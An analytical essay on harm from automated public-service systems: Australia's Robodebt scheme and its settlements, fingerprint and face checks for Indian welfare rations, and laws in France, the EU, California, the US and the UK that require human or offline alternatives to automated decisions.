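Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt because her income had varied. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case and avoid a ruling on the formula. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. In September he confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence that the person's income had been steady.

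On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged figures alone. Shortly afterwards it settled Amato's case, and the court declared that the averaged figures could not establish a debt. Renee Leon, a former head of Human Services, testified that the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, had at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme (Goulburn Post). Robert says he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

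Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. The court approved A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The government had already agreed to refund or cancel the debts.

After the Royal Commission made new evidence public, lawyers challenged that settlement as too small. In September 2025, the government agreed to a second settlement, which the court approved on June 23, 2026. The A$475 million is compensation for harm beyond the debts, and the government did not admit liability.

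| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts cancelled | A$1,751 million |
| First settlement | A$112 million |
| Second settlement: compensation | A$475 million |
| Second settlement: legal and administrative costs | Up to A$73.5 million |
| Total | About A$2.4 billion |

The total matches the cost of more than A$2.4 billion reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This suggests the cancelled debts include the A$746 million the government refunded to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each. Most of the A$2.4 billion is therefore money the government should never have claimed. The two settlements cost about A$660 million, and running the scheme added further costs.

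People had to register for the new compensation, and about 125,000 did, fewer than a third of those who had received debts. The compensation comes to A$3,800 per claimant before the litigation funder takes its share. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment, which allows larger claims for distress or psychiatric illness. In August 2026 the funder appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

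According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but don't expect to start paying individually assessed claims until mid-2028. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*).

### Inquiries into officials

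The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) records that the NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest. But it began one in April 2025, led by a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest with one of the six.

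In March 2026 the NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four. It blamed the departments' shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

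The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It also made no new recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the relevant ones from 2023. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of public servants.

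### Harm from averaging and harm from removing staff

The government could have used averaging or removed staff without doing both. Averaging produced false debts. Because staff had been removed, people with a simple explanation had no one to give it to, and even those who eventually proved they owed nothing spent weeks or months searching for records.

In the 2015 trials, staff handled cases manually, but if a welfare recipient did not respond, staff still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt. Having a human involved was therefore little protection in itself. The older system had been safer because officers had to look for evidence before they claimed a debt, and had the power to get it from employers.

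If the department had stopped averaging but kept the website and still given no telephone number, people who didn't respond would not have received false debts, because the department would have had no fortnightly figures to base them on. People would still have had to look for old payslips, and some would have paid small debts that cost more to collect than they were worth.

The second settlement mainly compensates people for the effects of averaging. Under the terms described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people whose debts were based entirely on income information they supplied themselves cannot claim anything, however hard that information was to find.

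The worst outcomes probably required both the formula and the automation. There would have been far fewer false debts without the formula, and automation let the department send out as many letters in a week as its officers used to review files in a year. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide. The settlement lets people who were close to someone who died seek compensation for their own psychiatric illness if a false debt contributed to the death.

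### Whether AI would have done better

Robodebt provides little evidence about how often AI systems make mistakes. Its formula was simple enough to check by hand, and government lawyers had identified the main problem before the scheme began, so it did not fail because a complex model was hard to understand or predict.

A more accurate model would not have solved the legal problem either. An AI system might have learned that students often work in the summer, and so correctly estimated which fortnights the woman worked. But it would still have been estimating her earnings, and the law required evidence. Even if it had been right in 95% of the 866,857 cases, it would have been wrong in about 43,000. Without an officer to call, those people would have been in much the same position as Robodebt's victims.

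Errors by such a model could also be harder to challenge as a group. Robodebt used the same flawed method on everyone, so the court's conclusion in Amato's case applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts. A learned model might be wrong about different people for different reasons, so a court might have to consider many cases separately. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the rules of automated systems so that independent experts could examine them, but this would reveal less about a learned model than about a formula.

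AI could, however, reduce the staff time needed for the older checks by reading payslips, drafting requests to employers and identifying the files where an overpayment is most likely. An officer would still decide whether there is a debt. That would have addressed the government's original complaint that staff could review only 20,000 files a year, without requiring recipients to prove they owed nothing.

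## Fingerprint and face checks for food rations in India

Millions of people in India have to prove their identity with a fingerprint scanner or a phone camera to collect food or money from the government. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran large experiments on such checks in two states. In Andhra Pradesh, people could still get paid without passing the check, and the reform reduced theft without excluding recipients. In Jharkhand, the check was compulsory and the fallback rarely worked, and between 1.5 and 2 million people lost their rations at some point. Both states used fingerprint matching, which is older than current AI, but the face checks that India made compulsory for mothers' and young children's rations in 2025 use AI.

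### How biometric matching goes wrong

Most of these checks use Aadhaar, a national identity number that the government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. India began issuing the numbers in 2010, and *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, a review by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), puts the total issued at almost 1.3 billion.

At enrolment, software typically reduces a fingerprint to a template, a list of the points where its ridges end or split. When the person later comes to collect a benefit, a scanner takes a new print, and the software scores how similar it is to the template. Two prints from the same finger never match exactly, because people press at different angles and skin changes. The software therefore accepts any score above a chosen threshold.

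A fingerprint or face check can turn away the right person (a false rejection) or accept the wrong one (a false acceptance). Moving the match threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 3% of the right people and accepts 1 in 100,000 of the wrong ones, while a looser one rejects 1% and accepts 1 in 10,000. For food rations the looser threshold would usually be better, because a thief with a stolen card would still almost always fail.

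Changing the match threshold does not help people whose fingerprints are too faint for the scanner to read. Farm and construction work wears ridges down, and older skin is drier and less elastic. The Wire's *Digital exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old woman who had enrolled in Aadhaar but could no longer pass the check because her hands had changed with age. She died without recovering her benefits. Like a false rejection, a poor internet connection can send a customer home without food, because the software cannot compare the prints.

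Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that about 312 million biometric Aadhaar checks take place each month and around 20.3 million, or 6.5%, fail. These are failed attempts, although the article treats them as 20 million people. Someone who fails twice and then succeeds adds two failures. Failures are not independent, because someone with worn fingertips is likely to fail every time. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of failing, only about 1 person in 3,600 would fail three times in a row. The failure rate therefore doesn't show how many people never get through, which is the number that matters.

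### Andhra Pradesh: smartcards with a manual fallback

In 2010, Andhra Pradesh began introducing smartcards for two benefits in eight districts with about 19 million rural residents. The benefits were wages from a public works programme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and a small monthly pension for people who were old, widowed or disabled. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports the results of an experiment in which a lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the cards early and 45 to get them more than two years later. The researchers surveyed about 8,100 households in 2012.

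Before the reform, workers collected their wages at a post office, which was often far away. Many gave their passbooks to a local official, who withdrew the cash for them and could keep some of it. Under the reform, the state hired banks, whose contractors employed women in the villages to pay people there. A worker inserted her card into a machine, which scanned her finger and compared the scan with the prints stored on the card. If a worker had no card, the same woman paid her in cash and recorded the payment on paper.

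After two years, only about half of all payments went to people with cards. Even so, workers in the early subdistricts spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment, which had taken almost two hours, and got their money six to ten days sooner. Their earnings from the programme rose by 24%, while government spending on it did not change significantly. The researchers estimate that leakage, the share of spending that never reached the intended people, fell from 31% to 18%. These percentages are less certain than the fall itself, because many households had several job cards and the researchers had to estimate how many. Leakage from pensions fell by nearly half, from a much lower starting level.

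The reform didn't shut people out of either programme. The share of households doing public work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of real people who had neither worked nor been paid. Once those people had cards, officials could no longer do this without them finding out, and apparently gave them real work instead. The researchers found no group that was worse off, but because the experiment compared groups, it cannot rule out harm to particular people.

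Among those who had used or enrolled for a card, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system. Counting everyone who did not answer as preferring the old system would lower these shares to 80% and 90%. Even so, most worried that the machine might fail, and only 29% of workers would have trusted the system enough to keep money in their card account, which they could choose not to do.

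The researchers at first thought the manual payments were a loophole, but later suspected that these payments had kept the reform from excluding people. The payments probably had a drawback too, since the number of "ghosts", people on the rolls who did not exist or had moved away, did not fall significantly.

### Jharkhand: compulsory checks for grain

Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, made fingerprint checks compulsory for subsidised grain. Private dealers sell this grain in ration shops, and from 2016 the state gave them machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, usually over the internet. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied a rollout in which 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries in total, got the machines in random order. They surveyed nearly 4,000 households.

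By itself, the check did not measurably reduce leakage. It raised the average household's cost of collecting grain by about 17%, partly because some people had to make several trips. The main losses fell on the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change. The value of the food they received fell by about 10%. Averaged over all households, the drop was about 2%, which an official looking at state totals could easily miss.

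If the fingerprint check failed, the government could send a one-time password to the customer's phone as a fallback. But Muralidharan and colleagues point out that few ration-card holders had a phone number that they could always use and that was correctly linked to Aadhaar. The press reported deaths from starvation in households that had lost their rations because they could not link a number.

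In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kg a month, gives customers 900 kg and sells the rest illegally. After ten months the records show that 1,000 kg should still be in the shop, so the state sends nothing the next month. But the dealer has already sold that grain, so the customers go without. Leakage fell sharply under this policy, but so did the amount of food households received.

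In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object to summaries that present this fall in leakage as an experimental result. They are right about the design, because although chance determined who got the machines first, the state introduced the new rule for supplies everywhere at once. The researchers could therefore only compare results before and after the rule. The finding that the check alone did not reduce leakage does come from the experiment.

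Households in Jharkhand were also much more divided about the new system than people in Andhra Pradesh had been.

### What else could explain the contrast

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Years of the experiment | 2010–2012 | 2016–2017 |
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Who handed it over | New staff in the village | The same dealers as before |
| What the scanner compared | Finger with card | Finger with Aadhaar records, usually online |
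| If the check failed | Payment recorded on paper | Password sent to a phone |
| Leakage | Fell from about 31% to 18% for wages | No measurable change from the check alone |
| Cost of collecting | 22 minutes less per wage payment | About 17% more |

Compulsion was only one of many differences between the two states. Andhra Pradesh had a reputation for good administration, and its senior officials gave the project a lot of attention. The state also replaced a slow and corrupt process with staff in the village, which would have helped even without scanners. In villages that switched, wage delays fell about as much for people without cards as for people with them, but leakage fell only among people with cards. Cards were not assigned at random, but the comparison suggests that the new staff saved time and the fingerprint checks reduced theft.

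The kind of theft was different too. A fingerprint check can stop an official from collecting wages in someone else's name, but Jharkhand's dealers could go on cheating customers who passed the check, for example by recording 5 kg of rice and handing over 4 kg. A customer could threaten to withhold her fingerprint until she got the full amount, but she would risk getting nothing.

Making the check compulsory may still explain much of the exclusion in Jharkhand, since a household that could not pass it had few other ways to get its grain. To measure the effect of compulsion properly, a state would have to install the same machines everywhere and let a random half of the shops serve people on paper when the check failed, which neither experiment did.

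### The government's case against fraud

Fraud can also take food and money from poor people. In the Andhra Pradesh control group, households said they had received nothing for about a quarter of the job cards that showed official wage payments. Most of these people had no rejected scan to complain about, and may not have known that anyone had claimed wages in their names. A government that keeps an easily abused paper system to avoid false rejections may deprive more people of their benefits than the scanner would.

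The checks can also save far more than they cost. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the new system in Andhra Pradesh reduced stolen wages by US$38.5 million a year and cost about US$4 million to run. In their later review, they cite evidence from cooking gas, where authenticated payments reduced diversion through fake accounts by 15% to 19%. The finance minister has credited direct payments with preventing nearly US$40 billion in theft over eight years, according to Biometric Update's *India transforming public finance with digital identity and biometrics*. Visible fraud may also weaken public support for welfare.

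National savings figures deserve less weight than the experiment, because a state saves just as much by removing a real widow whose fingerprint check failed as by removing a fake beneficiary. Officials can tell the two apart only by visiting people and asking what they received.

The government continues to extend the checks. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that customers would need biometric authentication for subsidised cooking-gas refills from October 1.

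### How much an override helps

A manual override lets a person with authority approve a claim after the machine has rejected it. A shopkeeper might take a thumbprint on paper, or a village official who knows the family might vouch for them. Suppose one million entitled households try to collect rations each month and the machine wrongly rejects 2% of them. Suppose also that 50,000 ghost cards are in circulation and, for simplicity, that the machine rejects them all, but careless or corrupt officials approve a tenth of them by hand.

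| Each month | No override | Override that resolves nine cases in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled households refused food | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Ghost cards that receive rations | 0 | 5,000 |

The override feeds 18,000 more families but allows 5,000 rations to be stolen. Most people would surely accept that theft to prevent so much hunger, though a government could reasonably worry about it. If there were half a million ghost cards, the choice would be harder, and the state would do better to investigate the cards than to leave 20,000 families without food.

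The harm also depends on whether the same households fail each month. If the same 20,000 households fail every month, they lose a whole year's food, but one visit to each could fix the problem permanently. If the failures are random, about 215,000 households will miss at least one month's ration in a year. The override would reduce that to about 24,000.

An override can also make fraud easier to find. If one shop approves 20% of its customers by hand while its neighbours approve 2%, an inspector should go there first. The dealer may be dishonest, but the scanner could also be broken, or many of the customers could be elderly labourers.

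### The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling

India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme in September 2018. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar’s success story deserves a closer look* notes that the judges split 4–1. The ruling lets the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, except for children, and bars private companies from requiring it for services such as bank accounts.

The majority recognised that compulsory checks could exclude people entitled to help, and said fallbacks were important. It relied partly on the government's assurance that nobody who deserved a benefit would lose it because authentication failed. The majority preferred to fix such failures rather than abandon a scheme that served so many people. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck the law down and wrote that people's dignity and rights should not depend on algorithms or probabilities.

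The protection is weaker in practice, because it depends on the shop having a fallback. As Muralidharan and colleagues report, fallbacks do not always exist and can be hard to use, and some public bodies and companies have demanded Aadhaar in defiance of the ruling. The Aadhaar Act also provides another means of identification for people who have no number, but it is less clear about people who have one and fail the check. A customer turned away by a dealer may have no written decision to challenge, and even if she eventually wins a case, it will be too late for the month when her family needed the food.

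### Face checks for mothers and young children

The nutrition programme for young children, pregnant women and nursing mothers runs through nearly 1.4 million village childcare centres called anganwadis, where families can collect rations to take home. Workers record deliveries in a government app, Poshan Tracker, which replaced 11 paper registers. In March 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that the programme had "no entry barriers for any beneficiary" (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

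By then the government was introducing face checks. It piloted them in August 2024 and offered them nationally as an option that December, according to New Kerala. They became compulsory for take-home rations in July 2025. A woman confirms her Aadhaar details with a one-time password sent to her phone, and a worker then photographs her face so the software can compare it with her Aadhaar photograph.

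The government says face checks prevent duplicate claims and ensure that rations reach the registered person. They also avoid the problem of worn fingerprints. But Aadhaar photographs can be many years old, and pregnancy can change a woman's weight and skin.

*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 15 anganwadi workers in three states and with women who had lost their rations. A 26-year-old new mother in Jharkhand no longer resembled a photograph taken when she was 18. She could not receive the password either, because her husband had the phone linked to her Aadhaar number with him on a construction site in Delhi. The centre removed her from its rolls. In Bihar, an anaemic woman who was nine months pregnant had gone four months without rations. She had travelled twice to update her photograph, and both times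 officials told her the server was down.

These accounts show that serious failures happened, but not how common they were. The article also overstates the role of Google's technology. A researcher found a Google tool in the app that detects faces in pictures, but Google says the tool cannot identify individuals, so other software must do the matching. The ministry has not disclosed whether it tested the system's accuracy on pregnant women before making it compulsory.

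### What the official figures count

| Date | What the government counted | Share of eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Completed the electronic identity check | 76.9% |
| December 2025 | Completed the initial documentation | 95% |
| December 2025 | Had received rations through the face check | 59% |
| June 2026 | Completed the identity check and face match | 97.87% |

The August figure comes from I-CONnect's *Automating exclusion*, and the December ones follow from the counts that Rizwan quotes. These figures don't establish Rizwan's conclusion that the system had locked out nearly half of those eligible, because some of the other 41% may have received food without a face check, and some centres had no food to give anyone.

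South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports the June figures, which the ministry gave in response to questions from two members of parliament. Of 43.7 million eligible people, 932,322 had not been matched. Kashmir Life's *Over 3,100 Anganwadi Centres in Jammu Kashmir Using Offline Poshan Tracker Mode* (2026) reports a separate official figure from July, when 97.65% of 48.1 million people had been matched, leaving about 1.1 million unmatched. The rate was 99.94% in Karnataka but only 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh. The ministry did not say how many people received their food late or not at all because of the checks, although the members had asked.

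A high matching rate can also hide exclusion, because it doesn't count people whom workers have removed from the rolls. Suppose a centre has 100 women and the software matches 90 of them. If the worker removes eight of the other ten, the rate rises to 90 out of 92, or 97.8%, with no additional matches. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed and add others who could pass. Nobody has shown how much this affected the national rate.

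The ministry could probably find out what happened to the people it has not matched. Its app recorded that more than 55 million people received supplementary nutrition on at least 15 days in May 2026, according to Prokerala's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). If the app records deliveries by person, officials could look up how many of the 932,322 got their food. They would also need to visit a sample of the women whom centres removed.

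### Fallbacks for the face check

The ministry has added some alternatives. Workers can match faces offline, and a woman who cannot visit the centre can nominate someone to collect her ration. There is also a telephone helpline in 17 languages, but the women Rizwan met had never heard of it. A February 2026 update to the app let pregnant and nursing women register with another document, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approved it.

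Offline matching helps where the connection is poor, and accepting other documents at registration helps women who cannot complete the Aadhaar check. Neither measure helps a woman whose face the software fails to recognise at the counter, and Rizwan reports that women who register with another document still need a face check. The ministry says each person needs to complete the password step and Aadhaar face match only once, but workers describe repeated scans. Both accounts could be right if later scans compare the face with the newer photograph taken at registration, which should also make them more accurate.

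Some workers give out food even when the software fails to find a match. Shyamla Devi, who has worked at a centre in Jharkhand since 2007, was told to remove at least four children because the software had failed to match their mothers. She kept feeding them by stretching the food she had for the others, though the Supreme Court's exception for children should have made this unnecessary.

Overrides like hers may become harder. One supervisor warned workers in a message that future supplies for children aged three to six would depend on how many of those children had passed a face check. Jharkhand similarly tied grain supplies to authenticated sales in 2017. A worker who knows every family in the village can still recognise a child the software has rejected, but under such a rule she would have no food to give them.

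## Laws that require a human or offline alternative

India's Supreme Court did not set a procedure or deadline that a customer could invoke at the counter after a failed identity check. Some other courts and legislatures have been more specific. French officials must accept a residence-permit application another way if the website makes it impossible to apply. From January 2027, large companies in California must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or book them a call.

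A legally required alternative can still be useless in practice. It may be too slow, too expensive or too hard to find, or its staff may have no power to change the outcome.

### Residence permits in France

In spring 2021 the French government made online applications compulsory for several kinds of residence permit, starting with students'. Groups that support migrants challenged the decree. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État (2022), France's highest administrative court, ruled that the government can require people to use an online service, but only if those people keep normal access to the public service and can effectively exercise their rights. Officials must consider how complicated the procedure is, what is at stake, how the online tool works and how easily its users can use it.

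Foreigners who cannot register an application may lose the right to stay in France or to work there, so the court required two safeguards for residence permits:

1. The state must help people who have no access to digital tools or have trouble with the application, in person if remote help is not enough.
2. If someone still cannot apply because of how the service is designed or run, the state must accept the application in another way.

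A student whose passport shows only one name cannot complete an online form that rejects an empty surname box. An adviser can sit beside her but cannot change the form, so officials must accept her application another way. She must try the website and the adviser first, however, and someone who could use the website but prefers not to has no right to a paper form. The court's English summary, *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online?*, explains that an alternative is necessary for particularly complex or sensitive procedures. A simple procedure with little at stake might not need one.

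The website was an ordinary online service, but the same reasoning could apply if the state replaced the form with an AI agent.

The government was slow to provide both safeguards. Students had to apply online from May 1, 2021, but the ministry did not plan to have the support fully in place until November. The court found this unlawful too. The decree that created an alternative route came in March 2023, more than nine months after the ruling. Its summary in the Journal officiel (2023) mentions only malfunctions of the service. This seems narrower than the ruling, because a form that rejects a single name may be working as designed.

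The court had ordered officials to accept applications by other means until the new rules arrived. In April 2023 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) said that local offices were still not complying and that the new decree had no effect because the ministry had not issued the detailed rules (*Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023)). LDH was one of the groups that had sued, and its statement does not show how many people officials turned away. But an applicant whose permit is about to expire cannot wait months for a second lawsuit.

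### Financial contracts in the European Union

An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online, gives customers the right to deal with a person. National rules based on it have applied since June 19, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

Under an EU directive, a firm that uses online tools must let customers speak to a person if they ask before signing a contract, and that person must speak the language of the contract information. The firm also has the burden of proving that it explained the contract adequately (Council of the EU, 2023). The directive's introductory notes mention chatbots and automated advice, and say that human help should be free and available during the firm's business hours (European Union).

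After signing, customers have this right only "in justified cases". The notes give contract renewals and major difficulties as examples, but add that the request should not place an undue burden on the firm. The right is therefore strongest while the firm is trying to make a sale, when it would probably answer questions anyway. A customer who later finds an unexpected charge may first have to use the chatbot to show that the case is justified.

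The directive sets no maximum wait and does not require the person the customer reaches to have any power to change the contract. This matters more after signing, because before then a customer who dislikes the answer can decline the contract. National authorities enforce the rules, and the European Commission does not have to report on how well they work until July 2030.

### California's right to reach a person

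California's governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. The law gives customers the right to reach a person at businesses that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sell goods or paid services to state residents. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), is titled "Customer service chatbots", but the right also applies on telephone lines and in chats where the company uses no AI.

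Customers must be able to ask for a person during business hours, either in ordinary words or through a menu. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. After connecting them, it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute rule does not cover emails, web forms or voicemail.

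A booked time would have helped many callers to the US Social Security Administration, which offered callbacks without estimating when they would come. But AB 1609 applies only to private businesses, so it doesn't help someone calling a government agency about a pension.

The fine is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers cannot sue under the law, so only public prosecutors can enforce it. The statute does not say whether each failed call is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 failed calls could cost a company almost $10 million. If months of poor service count as one violation, the fine would be at most $5,000, which would hardly matter to a company with $500 million in revenue. A company can defend itself by showing that it used "commercially reasonable" standards designed to comply.

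Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The limit was originally five minutes, and companies would have had to keep a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April that the bill covered even free services. In June, CalChamber (2026) was still asking for changes to the "arbitrary time clocks".

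The longer limit and the option of an appointment are sensible, because demand can jump after a power cut or a storm. Dropping the complaints process is harder to justify. Prosecutors can time a few calls themselves, but records of complaints would have helped them find the companies that regularly leave customers waiting.

The law also leaves out some important services. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), the bill's author, argued that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medicines, health care and utility accounts. But the final law exempts hospitals, and it exempts telephone and water companies that comply with separate state service rules. It also covers only paid services that have no free option, so it may leave out some customers with free bank accounts.

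### The American rule for government AI

The US government briefly had a much broader rule for its own agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It applied to AI that significantly affected people's rights or their access to services such as benefits. By December 2024, agencies had to:

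- notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits
- let people appeal to a person, where practicable
- offer a convenient way to opt out of the AI and use a human alternative, also where practicable

The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible. OMB considered it especially important where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where its absence would limit access to a service. In a White House example reported by DataGuidance, airline passengers could refuse a face scan without being delayed or losing their place in line. This matters because a traveller who is short of time could miss a flight by going to the back of the queue.

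Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used only to detect fraud, investigate crimes or protect computer systems. They could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. An agency that had already dismissed its clerks could presumably have argued hardship, even though it had caused that hardship itself.

In April 2025 the new administration replaced the memo. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, emphasise how much the two versions have in common. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they cannot meet the minimum standards. But the new memo drops the opt-out and the duty to notify people of decisions against them. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it also drops the duties to assess effects on equity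 and to reduce algorithmic discrimination.

*Memo 25-21* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, still requires that people affected by AI decisions have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It now provides for opting out only in pilot projects, and only "when possible". A benefit claimant can therefore ask a person to correct a bad decision but has no right to avoid the AI. If the AI stops her payments and the appeal takes two months, she has to pay her rent without them in the meantime.

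Agencies complied unevenly even with the stricter version. Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memo while at the White House, and Selbst compared what two departments reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 145 uses of AI that could affect rights or safety and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but it assessed the rest thoroughly. The Department of Justice listed 140 and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every system it had to assess, including face recognition and other biometric tools with well-known problems. The reports were due shortly after the 2024 election, when agencies knew the rules might change. The reports also do not show how many people opted out.

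### Decisions made entirely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank's automatic rejection of a loan application is a typical example. Firms can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents, though consent may mean little without an alternative. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Data protection authorities enforce the rule and can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

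Unlike AB 1609, which covers conversations, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions. A customer stuck with a chatbot that misunderstands her question has no claim under Article 22 unless the software also makes an important decision about her. A firm can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in the decision, so the rule depends heavily on whether that employee has any real influence on the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

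Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Since February 5, 2026, firms have generally been able to make significant decisions about people by software alone if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. According to the law firm Littler, the tighter restrictions now apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

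The Act treats a decision as automated if no person has "meaningful" involvement in it. Draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the person must understand the basis for the software's output and have real authority to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. An employee who approves every recommendation without looking at it would not count as meaningfully involved.

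Many employers apparently fall short of this. Chambers and Partners reports that the ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many firms with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Employers often did not realise this, so they probably were not telling rejected applicants that they could ask for a person. Thirty employers are too few for a national estimate, but the ICO (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply the requirement for meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

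### A right not to use the internet

Some legal scholars want a more general right. In a 2024 article, Dariusz Kloza considered a right not to use the internet, which would let people deal with public bodies, and perhaps essential businesses, without going online. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva supported adding a right to digital integrity to their constitution, which includes a "right to an offline life".

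With a general right, people would not have to prove that they need help. Under the French ruling, a man with failing eyesight has to struggle with the website and an adviser before he can claim an alternative. Some people who can use a computer also have good reasons to stay offline. A woman whose husband reads her messages may prefer to discuss her benefits at a counter. Offline routes also help everyone during an outage, and the pregnant woman in Bihar who lost her rations could have used one.

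The main objection to these laws is that other taxpayers would have to pay for what may be only a preference. Governments already make people fill in forms and keep records they dislike, and it is not obvious why having to use a website should be different. The case for a right to an alternative is much stronger where people have no choice about dealing with an organisation. Someone who dislikes online shopping can go to a shop, but people have to file their tax returns with the tax authority.

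A right to offline service also doesn't guarantee access to a person. A pension office that closed its website and had an AI agent answer every call would respect a right not to use the internet, but callers would be no better off. Conversely, a company that has only ever offered help by online chat can comply with AB 1609 without opening a telephone line. Some people need both a human and an offline alternative, but a law written for people who need one can easily fail to help those who need the other.

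### Whether the alternative is real

| | Fast enough? | Affordable? | Easy to find? | Can staff change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling | No deadline | No rule on travel costs | Only after trying the website and the support | They must accept the application |
| EU financial directive | No maximum wait | Free | No specific rule for the human option | They only have to explain the contract |
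| California's AB 1609 | 15 minutes or an appointment | No rule on charges | Yes, through ordinary requests | No rule |
| US memo of 2024 | "Timely" appeals | Appeals without unnecessary burden | "Prominent" opt-out | Yes, where practicable |
| US memo of 2025 | "Timely" appeals | Appeals without unnecessary burden | No general opt-out | On appeal, "when appropriate" |
| EU Article 22 | Usually one month | Usually free | Firms must disclose such decisions | Yes, under regulators' guidance |

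California's law is the most precise about time, but it doesn't require that the human have authority to change the decision. A company could comply by connecting every customer within 15 minutes to a contractor who can only read out what the software decided. Under Article 22, the reviewer should be able to reverse the decision, but this can take a month, which is a long time for someone whose bank account the software has frozen.

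A better law would combine the two by setting a short time limit for reaching a person and requiring that the person have the power to fix the problem or pass it to a colleague who can. The second requirement would be harder to enforce. Anyone can time a call, but a reviewer who rarely changes a decision may lack the power to do so or may find that the software is usually right. An inspector could tell which by submitting test cases with obvious errors.

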